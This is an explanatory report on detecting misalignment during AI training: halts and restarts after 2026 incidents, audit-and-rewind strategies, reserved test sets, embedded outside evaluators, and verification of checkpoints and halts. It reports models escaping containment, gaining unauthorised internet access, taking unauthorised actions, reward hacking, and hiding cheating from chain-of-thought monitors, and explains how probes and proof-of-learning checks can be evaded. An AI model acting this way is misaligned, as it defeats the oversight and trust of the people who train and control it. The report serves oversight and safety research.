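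To test whether suspicious tasks in the interval caused the problem, researchers can go back to the earlier checkpoint and train several copies through the same interval, half with those tasks and half without. For example, all five copies with the tasks might develop the problem while none of the five without them do. If the tasks made no difference and five of the ten copies were going to develop it anyway, the chance of exactly this split would be one in 252. Because the interval is short, training all ten copies would use about as much computation as 1,250 steps of the run, or 6% of it.

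This search works best when the cause is local. But a habit may build up over thousands of steps and cross a test's threshold in an interval that contributed little to it. It may also come from a general pressure to score well, spread over hundreds of environments, so that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Apollo Research has the impression that developers' staff trace nearly every current failure to something local, such as a bad set of examples or a broken reward model, and worries that they have an incentive to do so because it means a quick repair. To guard against this, the developer can train copies with and without the suspect tasks. If the problem returns in the copies trained without them, the developer has not found the cause.

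Some evidence suggests that many current problems do come from faulty rewards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in and described their behaviour as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

### What started and ended the halts of 2026

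Most of the training halts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 followed incidents, and the companies restarted mainly after strengthening containment and monitoring.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of executing code. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others had to wait for further changes.

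The two-week pause in RL that OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI gave two main reasons for the pause: the break-in, and its own conclusion on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more activities.

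When OpenAI made the announcement, many Astra workloads were still on hold until it could move them to environments that met its strictest security requirements. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. This order is sensible because researchers need to run the model to find out what is wrong with it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the slowdown more directly to the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes him saying the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's statement does not cite a particular alignment test or internal measurement as the trigger, and it describes no rollback. Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI had not said whether it reverted its other models after discovering that its agents were communicating without permission. Better isolation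 limits what a misbehaving model can do, but it does not change the weights that produce the behavior.

OpenAI announced another halt on 25 September, after an internal research model gained limited access to the internet during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September, while KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September. OpenAI stopped this run two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. TechSpot reports that an automatic shutdown should have stopped it sooner but failed.

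OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites over the summer, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* presents the two events together. But according to TechSpot, OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the research model's internet access. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools.

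OpenAI said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, six days after the announcement, with no internet access during training. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

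OpenAI treated the model involved in the incident differently. According to TechSpot, the company will not resume training that model and plans a fresh run with additional alignment improvements. This is the clearest reported case of a developer abandoning a run after an alarm. TechSpot does not say whether the fresh run will repeat pretraining, and it gives no technical reason for choosing a new run over a rollback.

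OpenAI had fairly clear reasons to separate the two decisions. It could restart other runs once it trusted the containment, but the research model had already acted outside its limits. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. Containment therefore has to work even when alignment is incomplete. It is necessary for restarting, but it is not sufficient evidence that a particular checkpoint is fit for more training.

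For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk RL environments to train unreleased models. The pause came after Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three incidents had occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than what Anthropic reported.

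Anthropic restarted after adding its new escape classifier to those environments. By 31 August, most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold for human review, and others for an updated version of the classifier. Anthropic was then still using interpretability, among other methods, to investigate why its models had acted as they did. It had therefore resumed most RL before it could say how far the models had understood that they were acting on real systems.

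Findings about the models or their training led to some other halts. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks because of the model's behaviour in use. It restored limited access after turning the failures into new evaluations, improving the model's alignment, starting to monitor whole sequences of actions and giving users more control. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests. Both decisions restricted the use of a model, not its training.

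The example closest to a training gate is Anthropic's April freeze of its RL environments, which followed a build-up of faulty tasks. To end the freeze, Anthropic required rewards and environments to meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment had to pass certification again before entering another run. Staff can check this condition one environment at a time.

The company did not report in any of these cases that it halted because of a change in a checkpoint's features or probe readings. OpenAI's activation classifiers may have contributed to the alert in September, but that alert concerned an action in progress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A halt that depends on an incident comes too late to prevent it, and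 no one can predict when the next one will happen.

### How a repair can hide the problem

If a developer penalises a sign of misbehaviour, the model may learn to stop misbehaving or only to stop showing the sign. Training tends to produce whichever is easier to learn.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its chain of thought mentioned cheating. The model then wrote about cheating less but often kept doing it. A monitor that read the chain of thought therefore caught less of the cheating, and anyone who judged the fix by that monitor would have overestimated how well it worked.

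For this reason, developers try to keep the chain of thought out of the training signal, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally included it. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored the chain of thought of some released models during RL, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. The models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini versions. OpenAI found no clear signs that their reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that had learned to leave things out of its reasoning might not show clear signs of it.

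Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had also trained on the chain of thought. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the software behind its RL environments and added technical protections when it rebuilt that software during the April freeze. A developer that wants to count innocent-looking reasoning as evidence should therefore confirm from its records that no grader saw that reasoning. If it fine-tuned the model on examples written by an earlier model, it should check the earlier model's training too.

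A developer can weaken the evidence even if no grader reads the chain of thought. Apollo is concerned about the accumulated effect of many small repairs. If cheating becomes so frequent that it interferes with training, the developer may fix the grader and restart from before the cheating began, or add examples meant to overwrite the habit. Each decision may be reasonable, but over a long run the developer keeps the changes that make warning signs disappear and discards the others, which has much the same effect as penalizing the signs directly.

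Apollo considers this most serious for evidence that developers deliberately avoid training on, such as the chain of thought. Nobody knows how many repairs are too many. Apollo recommends recording each intervention and the observation that prompted it, which is a useful first step. An inspector would reasonably trust a clean chain of thought less if the log showed 30 changes made in response to earlier chains of thought.

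Fixing the cause of an alarm is less likely to hide a problem than penalising the model for setting it off. Suppose a probe for reward hacking starts to rise, and the developer uses it only to decide when to stop the run and where to look for the cause. The developer finds the exploitable task, fixes it, rolls back and trains again. The model never receives a lower reward for a high probe reading, so training gives it no direct incentive to avoid the probe. It could still learn a kind of cheating that the probe misses, but only by chance, and this becomes more likely if the developer repeats the process many times.

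### Detecting, rewinding and retrying

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes an alignment strategy built on this cycle. It assumes that developers will not soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, so it recommends that they concentrate on catching and correcting failures.

The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model and audits it at several points with largely independent methods, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer quickly looks for an approximate cause. It might read RL logs, test other checkpoints, or use influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a behaviour. It then rewinds the run as far as necessary, changes the training and tries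 again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment is proving so difficult.

The strategy requires evidence about the cause but not a complete theory of it. Under the essay's standard for alarms, a finding deserves a response if it leads well-informed experts to think that the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. This standard doesn't require proof, but it leaves more room for disagreement than a numerical halt rule.

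Much depends on whether the audits can detect serious misalignment. According to the essay, researchers had seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that would clearly have evaded thorough testing. The incidents of summer 2026 are mixed evidence. Anthropic's audits failed to predict what Claude Mythos 5 did, but the exercise the company designed afterwards easily brought out the behaviour, so a better test could have found the problem.

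The essay also acknowledges that repeating the cycle selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. It suggests that a developer with many different, excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while one with two or three tests could be misled after a handful of attempts. The danger also depends on how often training produces a misaligned model.

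To see why, suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and pass every sound one. Half of all attempts produce a sound model with a good recipe, but only a tenth do with a bad one. The developer thinks it is equally likely to have either recipe.

| | Good recipe | Bad recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt produces a sound model, which passes | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that it produces a misaligned model that passes | 5% | 9% |
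| Chance that it fails | 45% | 81% |

If the first attempt passes, the chance that the model is misaligned is

(5% + 9%) / (55% + 19%) ≈ 19%.

Now suppose that five attempts fail before the sixth passes. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.45⁵ ≈ 1.8% with the good recipe and 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% with the bad one. The developer therefore probably has the bad recipe, and the chance that the sixth model is misaligned rises to about 42%. A pass after five failures is much less reassuring than a pass at the first attempt, even though the tests are just as good.

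This assumes that the developer changes nothing important between attempts. If a repair removes the real cause, it improves the recipe, and the earlier failures matter less. That is a strong reason to establish the cause by experiment before retrying. The number of failed attempts is also worth recording and reporting with the final result, since a reviewer who sees only the successful model would arrive at 19% instead of 42%.

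Developers can test the whole set of audits by having researchers who know all of them build a misaligned model designed to pass. If the model passes, the audits need improvement. A failed attempt is only indirect evidence of safety, according to the essay, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The essay also predicts that the strategy will become unreliable once models greatly surpass people at reasoning, because they might find ways around the audits that no human tester has thought of. The strategy doesn't help a developer that cannot afford to discard training, since each cycle may discard a large part of an expensive run.

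### Training on internal signals and keeping tests in reserve

A developer might train a model on its own internal activity, for example by using a probe's reading as part of the reward or by blocking an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. Many safety researchers think developers should never do this, because interpretability would then stop working as an independent test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the option before ruling it out.

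Nanda's main reason is that some goals are hard to specify from the outside. Two models may give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other because it detects that it is being monitored. A grader that sees only the answer would reward both equally, but a signal from inside the model might distinguish them. He also argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already accept this when they train on behaviour, and experiments need to test whether the problem is worse when they train on internal activity.

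He accepts that losing interpretability as a test is the strongest concern, but replies that its value as a test is also uncertain, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. That distrust is fair for current probes, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do in a frontier run. Even a mediocre test provides some independent evidence, and a developer that trains on it may lose that evidence before anyone knows how useful it was.

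Nanda suspects that the results of training against a probe depend heavily on the details. If the developer uses one fixed probe, the model may learn to evade it while still representing the concept in a form that a new probe could find. A probe retrained every 100 steps would keep detecting the concept as its representation changed. Retraining would probably be more effective at changing the model, but it might also produce a model whose concepts no probe can detect.

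Nanda is more hopeful about methods that influence which of several solutions a model learns. If a model can do well on a task without using an unwanted concept, blocking that concept only has to make the bad solution less convenient than the good one. This worked to some extent in experiments he helped carry out. But if the only way to earn the reward is to defeat the safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand the full pressure of training.

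Researchers also disagree about how soon companies might use internal signals in training. Nanda thinks that frontier training software is so complicated to change that companies wouldn't do this casually. Others replied that an engineer could add a probe's score to an RL reward in a few days. If it is that easy, developers need an explicit rule about which internal signals may enter training, and researchers should run the experiments Nanda wants on models that nobody intends to deploy.

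A developer can guard against several of these problems by dividing its tests into a correction set and a reserved set before the run. Engineers use the correction set to find problems, choose repairs and check whether the repairs work. They do not see the reserved set or train on anything derived from it. OpenAI's new evaluations for its long-task model would belong in a correction set, because the company built them from the same failures it was trying to repair.

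Comparing the correction set with the reserved set can reveal a superficial repair. Suppose a model misbehaves in 12% of the 300 scenarios in each set before the repair, and afterward in 1% of the correction set and 9% of the reserved set. Failures in the reserved set have fallen from 36 to 27, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model has learned to pass the tests that engineers used, but there is little evidence that it behaves better elsewhere.

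The reserved set should include internal tests as well as behavioural ones, and they should differ in method. Two probes that read nearly the same direction in the same layer are not independent, so a repair that hides a concept from one would probably hide it from the other. A reserved probe might use different training examples and layers.

The people who run the reserved tests should tell the engineers only whether the model passed. If engineers learn which scenarios the model failed and change the training in response, those scenarios become part of the correction set and the developer has to replace them. The supply of good new tests therefore limits how many times a developer can repair a model and still have independent evidence about the result.

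Engineers should also not use the reserved tests to choose among several repairs. Suppose they try ten, none of which works, and the reserved tests miss the problem 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten models passes anyway is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the engineers use the correction set to choose one repair and run the reserved tests once, a repair that doesn't work has a 20% chance of passing.

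## Letting outsiders confirm what the checkpoints show

Nobody outside a company can tell whether it really carried out the inspections it reports. A regulator may need to know before it approves the next stage of training. A rival that has agreed to slow down wants evidence that it is not the only one doing so, and a government wants the same assurance about companies in another country. Each of them would have to confirm four claims:

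| Claim | How it could be false | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint came from the declared run | The company shows a better-behaved model | A training record that outsiders can partly repeat |
| The company withheld no checkpoints | It leaves out some from the middle of RL | A code identifying each checkpoint, handed over during the run |
| The inspection happened as described | Staff repeated a test until the model passed | Outsiders run the tests themselves |
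| The company obeyed a halt | Training continued on other chips | Records of what the chips were doing |

### What a company would declare

Outsiders can compare a checkpoint with the planned run only if the company has declared its plans. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did so. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests what companies could disclose before a frontier run. The list includes the expected dates, computation and capabilities, the pretraining data, the computing cluster's location and size, security measures, and plans for monitoring the model during training. It also includes who will test the model and how long they will have.

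Several of these items depend on one another, so a regulator can check whether they are consistent. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about 30 days. If the company had declared a 90-day run, the regulator could ask how it planned to use the cluster for the other 60 days.

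Companies may object that dates and computing budgets reveal their costs and release plans. Belfield would weigh that harm against the public benefit of disclosing each item, and would share some details only with governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is adequate and tell only its government which measures it uses. He expects the extra work to be small, because companies already hold all this information.

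For a gate based on checkpoints, the declaration should also include the inspection schedule and the halt rule. Both would fit under Belfield's item on monitoring and can be declared without revealing how to build the model.

### Three levels of access

Someone still has to compare a declaration with the run itself. Apollo Research proposes three levels of access for outside assessors and distinguishes two kinds of secret that assessors might expose. Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a company can protect them by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves. Concentrated secrets, such as a model's architecture, fit into a few sentences, so once an assessor knows them, only a confidentiality agreement protects them.

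In a checkpoint evaluation, assessors test intermediate checkpoints and read their chains of thought, without seeing the training data or algorithms. They look mainly for tendencies related to scheming. The company can run a fixed set of tests that the assessors send, or let them query the checkpoints directly and follow up on surprising answers. Apollo prefers direct access. The company has more control if it runs the tests itself, but the assessors have to trust that it used the right checkpoint.

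The main secret at risk is the chains of thought, which a competitor could use to train its own model. The competitor would need a large collection of them, so a limit on outgoing data offers good protection. A company may also hesitate to run outsiders' code, but it could have AI agents scan the code first.

A data inspection covers the examples used for fine-tuning, the RL environments and reward models, and records of the model's attempts at RL tasks. Assessors can find out whether the model schemed during training and was rewarded for it, which a separate test cannot establish. They can also look for behaviour that somebody planted. A company might train a model to secretly serve a particular person, or to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. Testers would have to guess the trigger, but it would probably appear in the training data.

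These inspections expose many of a company's secrets at once, because assessors can't make sense of RL records without knowing how the company scores and filters attempts. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Assessors could also write instructions for an AI grader, and the company would run the grader on its data and return the scores. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an evaluator searched private training data for dangerous biological knowledge without being able to read the data directly. But assessors can't easily improve their questions without seeing some raw examples.

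In a process review, assessors read the log of interventions that Apollo Research wants companies to keep, which shows how often the company responded to a warning sign by making it disappear. The log reveals less than the data does, and the company can redact parts of it. But companies have an incentive to understate how often they intervened, so assessors would need to compare the log with other records. For example, if the saved checkpoints show that on day 24 training branched off from an earlier point, the log should include the reason.

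### What interpretability would need

Checkpoint evaluations of this kind use only the text a model produces. Assessors also need the model's activations to use probes and crosscoders, and steering requires software that can change those activations while the model runs. An ordinary connection for sending prompts and receiving answers doesn't let assessors read or change activations.

Assessors could work on the company's computers and export only their results, instead of taking the weights away. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. If the company allowed 100 megabytes of data to leave each day, copying the weights out would take about 27 years. Probe scores for a million texts, at ten bytes each, would use a tenth of one day's allowance.

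Raw activations reveal more than scores do. For example, the length of each list of activations reveals the network's width, a single number that is a valuable secret. The company could hide the width by letting the assessors' software read the activations and return only scores. But assessors can't explore an unfamiliar feature from scores alone, so a company that wants a thorough inspection will probably have to let a few people see the activations under a confidentiality agreement.

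The assessors also need a part of the system that the engineers running the training cannot read, because a reserved probe loses its value if those engineers obtain it. The assessors can check the arrangement with a blind test, in which a separate team at the company places deceptive copies among the checkpoints. If the results never flag a copy, either the tools are weak or the software is not returning real readings.

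### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, however, has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and in July 2026 Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints.

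In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his statement that they would help assess training pipelines as well as completed models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. If that team can load intermediate checkpoints and record their activations, METR's staff presumably can too.

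An early outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR reported on a checkpoint under the same terms, readers might learn that METR was satisfied but be unable to judge its reasons.

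Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are good reasons not to equate METR's access with government supervision, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the quality of Anthropic's evidence.

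On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangement.

| Evaluator | Access to intermediate checkpoints | Access to internal activity |
|---|---|---|
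| METR at Anthropic | Probably, if Anthropic's risk team has it | Probably, on the same condition |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected training checkpoints, with training data and records of interventions | Not listed for the first stage |
| METR at OpenAI | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Not listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not listed, but its task includes monitoring training runs | Yes |
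| Transluce at OpenAI | Not listed; it gets a few models and transcripts from earlier training runs | Not listed |

Two of OpenAI's agreements therefore explicitly cover intermediate checkpoints, and Goodfire's covers internal activity. Apollo's agreement comes close to combining all three of its levels of access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months on questions including whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. METR can choose its own priorities within the RL run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

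Goodfire's work comes closest to the inspections a checkpoint gate would need, but it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, so outsiders may learn something about what training changes inside a frontier model, but that would not independently confirm OpenAI's claims about a particular run.

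The restrictions on publishing matter even more for a training gate than for a release gate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. A model still in training is internal by definition, so under these terms the public would learn nothing about its checkpoints. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Apollo has more freedom to publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

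In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised assessors employee-like access, and several researchers think the agreements fall short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees or reading their messages could reveal a checkpoint or a failed test that nobody had mentioned to the assessors. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

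The pilots are also temporary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Quarterly reports would be too slow for a halt rule, because a 60-day RL run could start and finish between two of them. Assessors confirming a halt decision need to see each inspection result when the company does.

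### Proving where a checkpoint came from

People working inside a company can still examine the wrong file. To guard against this, the company can compute a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. It sends the hashes to a regulator on a fixed schedule, such as every 500 training steps. The regulator later chooses which checkpoints to examine and recomputes their hashes. If a hash doesn't match, the company has altered or replaced the file. If a scheduled hash never arrived, a checkpoint is missing.

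Hashes reveal almost nothing about the weights, so even a rival could receive them. But they cannot expose a company that trains a well-behaved decoy from the start and sends only the decoy's hashes. To detect that, inspectors need evidence from the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for this purpose, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
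2. The company keeps a record of each training run, including its settings, its data and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a sample of chips, and the company has to match each one to a declared run.
4. Inspectors repeat parts of the recorded run to test whether that training really leads from one checkpoint to the next.
5. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors do not know about.

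Sampling works well against large secret runs because they occupy so many chips. Suppose a decoy hides a run on 1% of a company's chips, and each chip saves at least one snapshot during it. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one from the secret run is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Sampling is less likely to catch a small change to a declared run than a large one. Suppose inspectors divide the run into 1,000 equal parts and repeat 30 of them at random, using about 3% of the original computation. If the company falsified 100 parts, the inspectors have a 96% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 3%. A short period of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially, so inspectors should also repeat the parts where the weights or the test results changed most.

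Step 4 is a version of proof-of-learning, a 2021 method whose early forms were easy to cheat. Repeating a training step rarely produces exactly the same weights, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a computer gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues exploited that tolerance by inventing intermediate checkpoints and slightly altering the training data so that each checkpoint seemed to lead to the next. This took less computation than training the model.

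Researchers have since found partial remedies. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud built a test on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint is no better at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on, the training record is probably false. Their tests detected every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled rounding during training so that different types of chip produced identical weights. A verifier then doesn't have to allow for small differences, which a forger could exploit. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the method still needs to be demonstrated at that scale.

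RL adds a difficulty because the model's attempts depend on random choices and on outside software that may behave differently next time. The company would therefore have to save the attempts. Inspectors could then repeat the weight updates and check whether the checkpoint was reasonably likely to produce the saved attempts.

These methods can establish which training produced a checkpoint, even if the company and the inspectors distrust each other, but they don't help determine whether the checkpoint is deceptive.

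### Confirming a halt

A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to confirm, because a data centre's electricity use would fall. But companies normally stop only part of their work. When OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold, it continued smaller-scale training and testing and kept its products available to customers, so its chips could have been just as busy as if the run had gone ahead.

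Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing. Comparing two snapshots of the weights from a day apart would help, since weights change when a model trains but not when it only serves customers. Power use or network traffic alone could mislead inspectors about RL, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which looks like serving customers. To confirm that a company had stopped a particular run, inspectors would also have to match each changing set of weights to a run the company was still allowed to continue.

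### Limits between states

Governments that distrust each other would probably want simpler rules. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a draft treaty based mainly on the amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would apply these limits:

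| Total training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it, and a run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 times over the upper limit. Since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, Scher and colleagues would rather set the limits too low than too high. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

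To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks would be enough, partly because an owner could refuse to install the necessary software. Shavit's scheme has the same problem, at least on chips that companies already own.

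For runs between the two limits, inspectors would confirm that the company used only approved training methods. A new method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. The coalition would restrict such research because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. If efficiency tripled every year, as past trends suggest, a run of 10²⁴ operations in two years could match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ today.

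The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open, but says they may include:

- an alignment field with a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop further AI

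Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Interpretability is not among the suggested conditions, and Scher and colleagues think it can do little at present. They accept that researchers can sometimes identify and activate features, but consider the rest of a model's workings effectively opaque.

Interpretability could still help meet the conditions on alignment. The coalition could require checkpoint inspections in the runs it monitors, have researchers record their predictions beforehand, and keep a record of how often the predictions were right. But every model in that record would have used at most 10²⁴ operations, so a decision to allow larger runs would again depend on how well findings from smaller models carry over.
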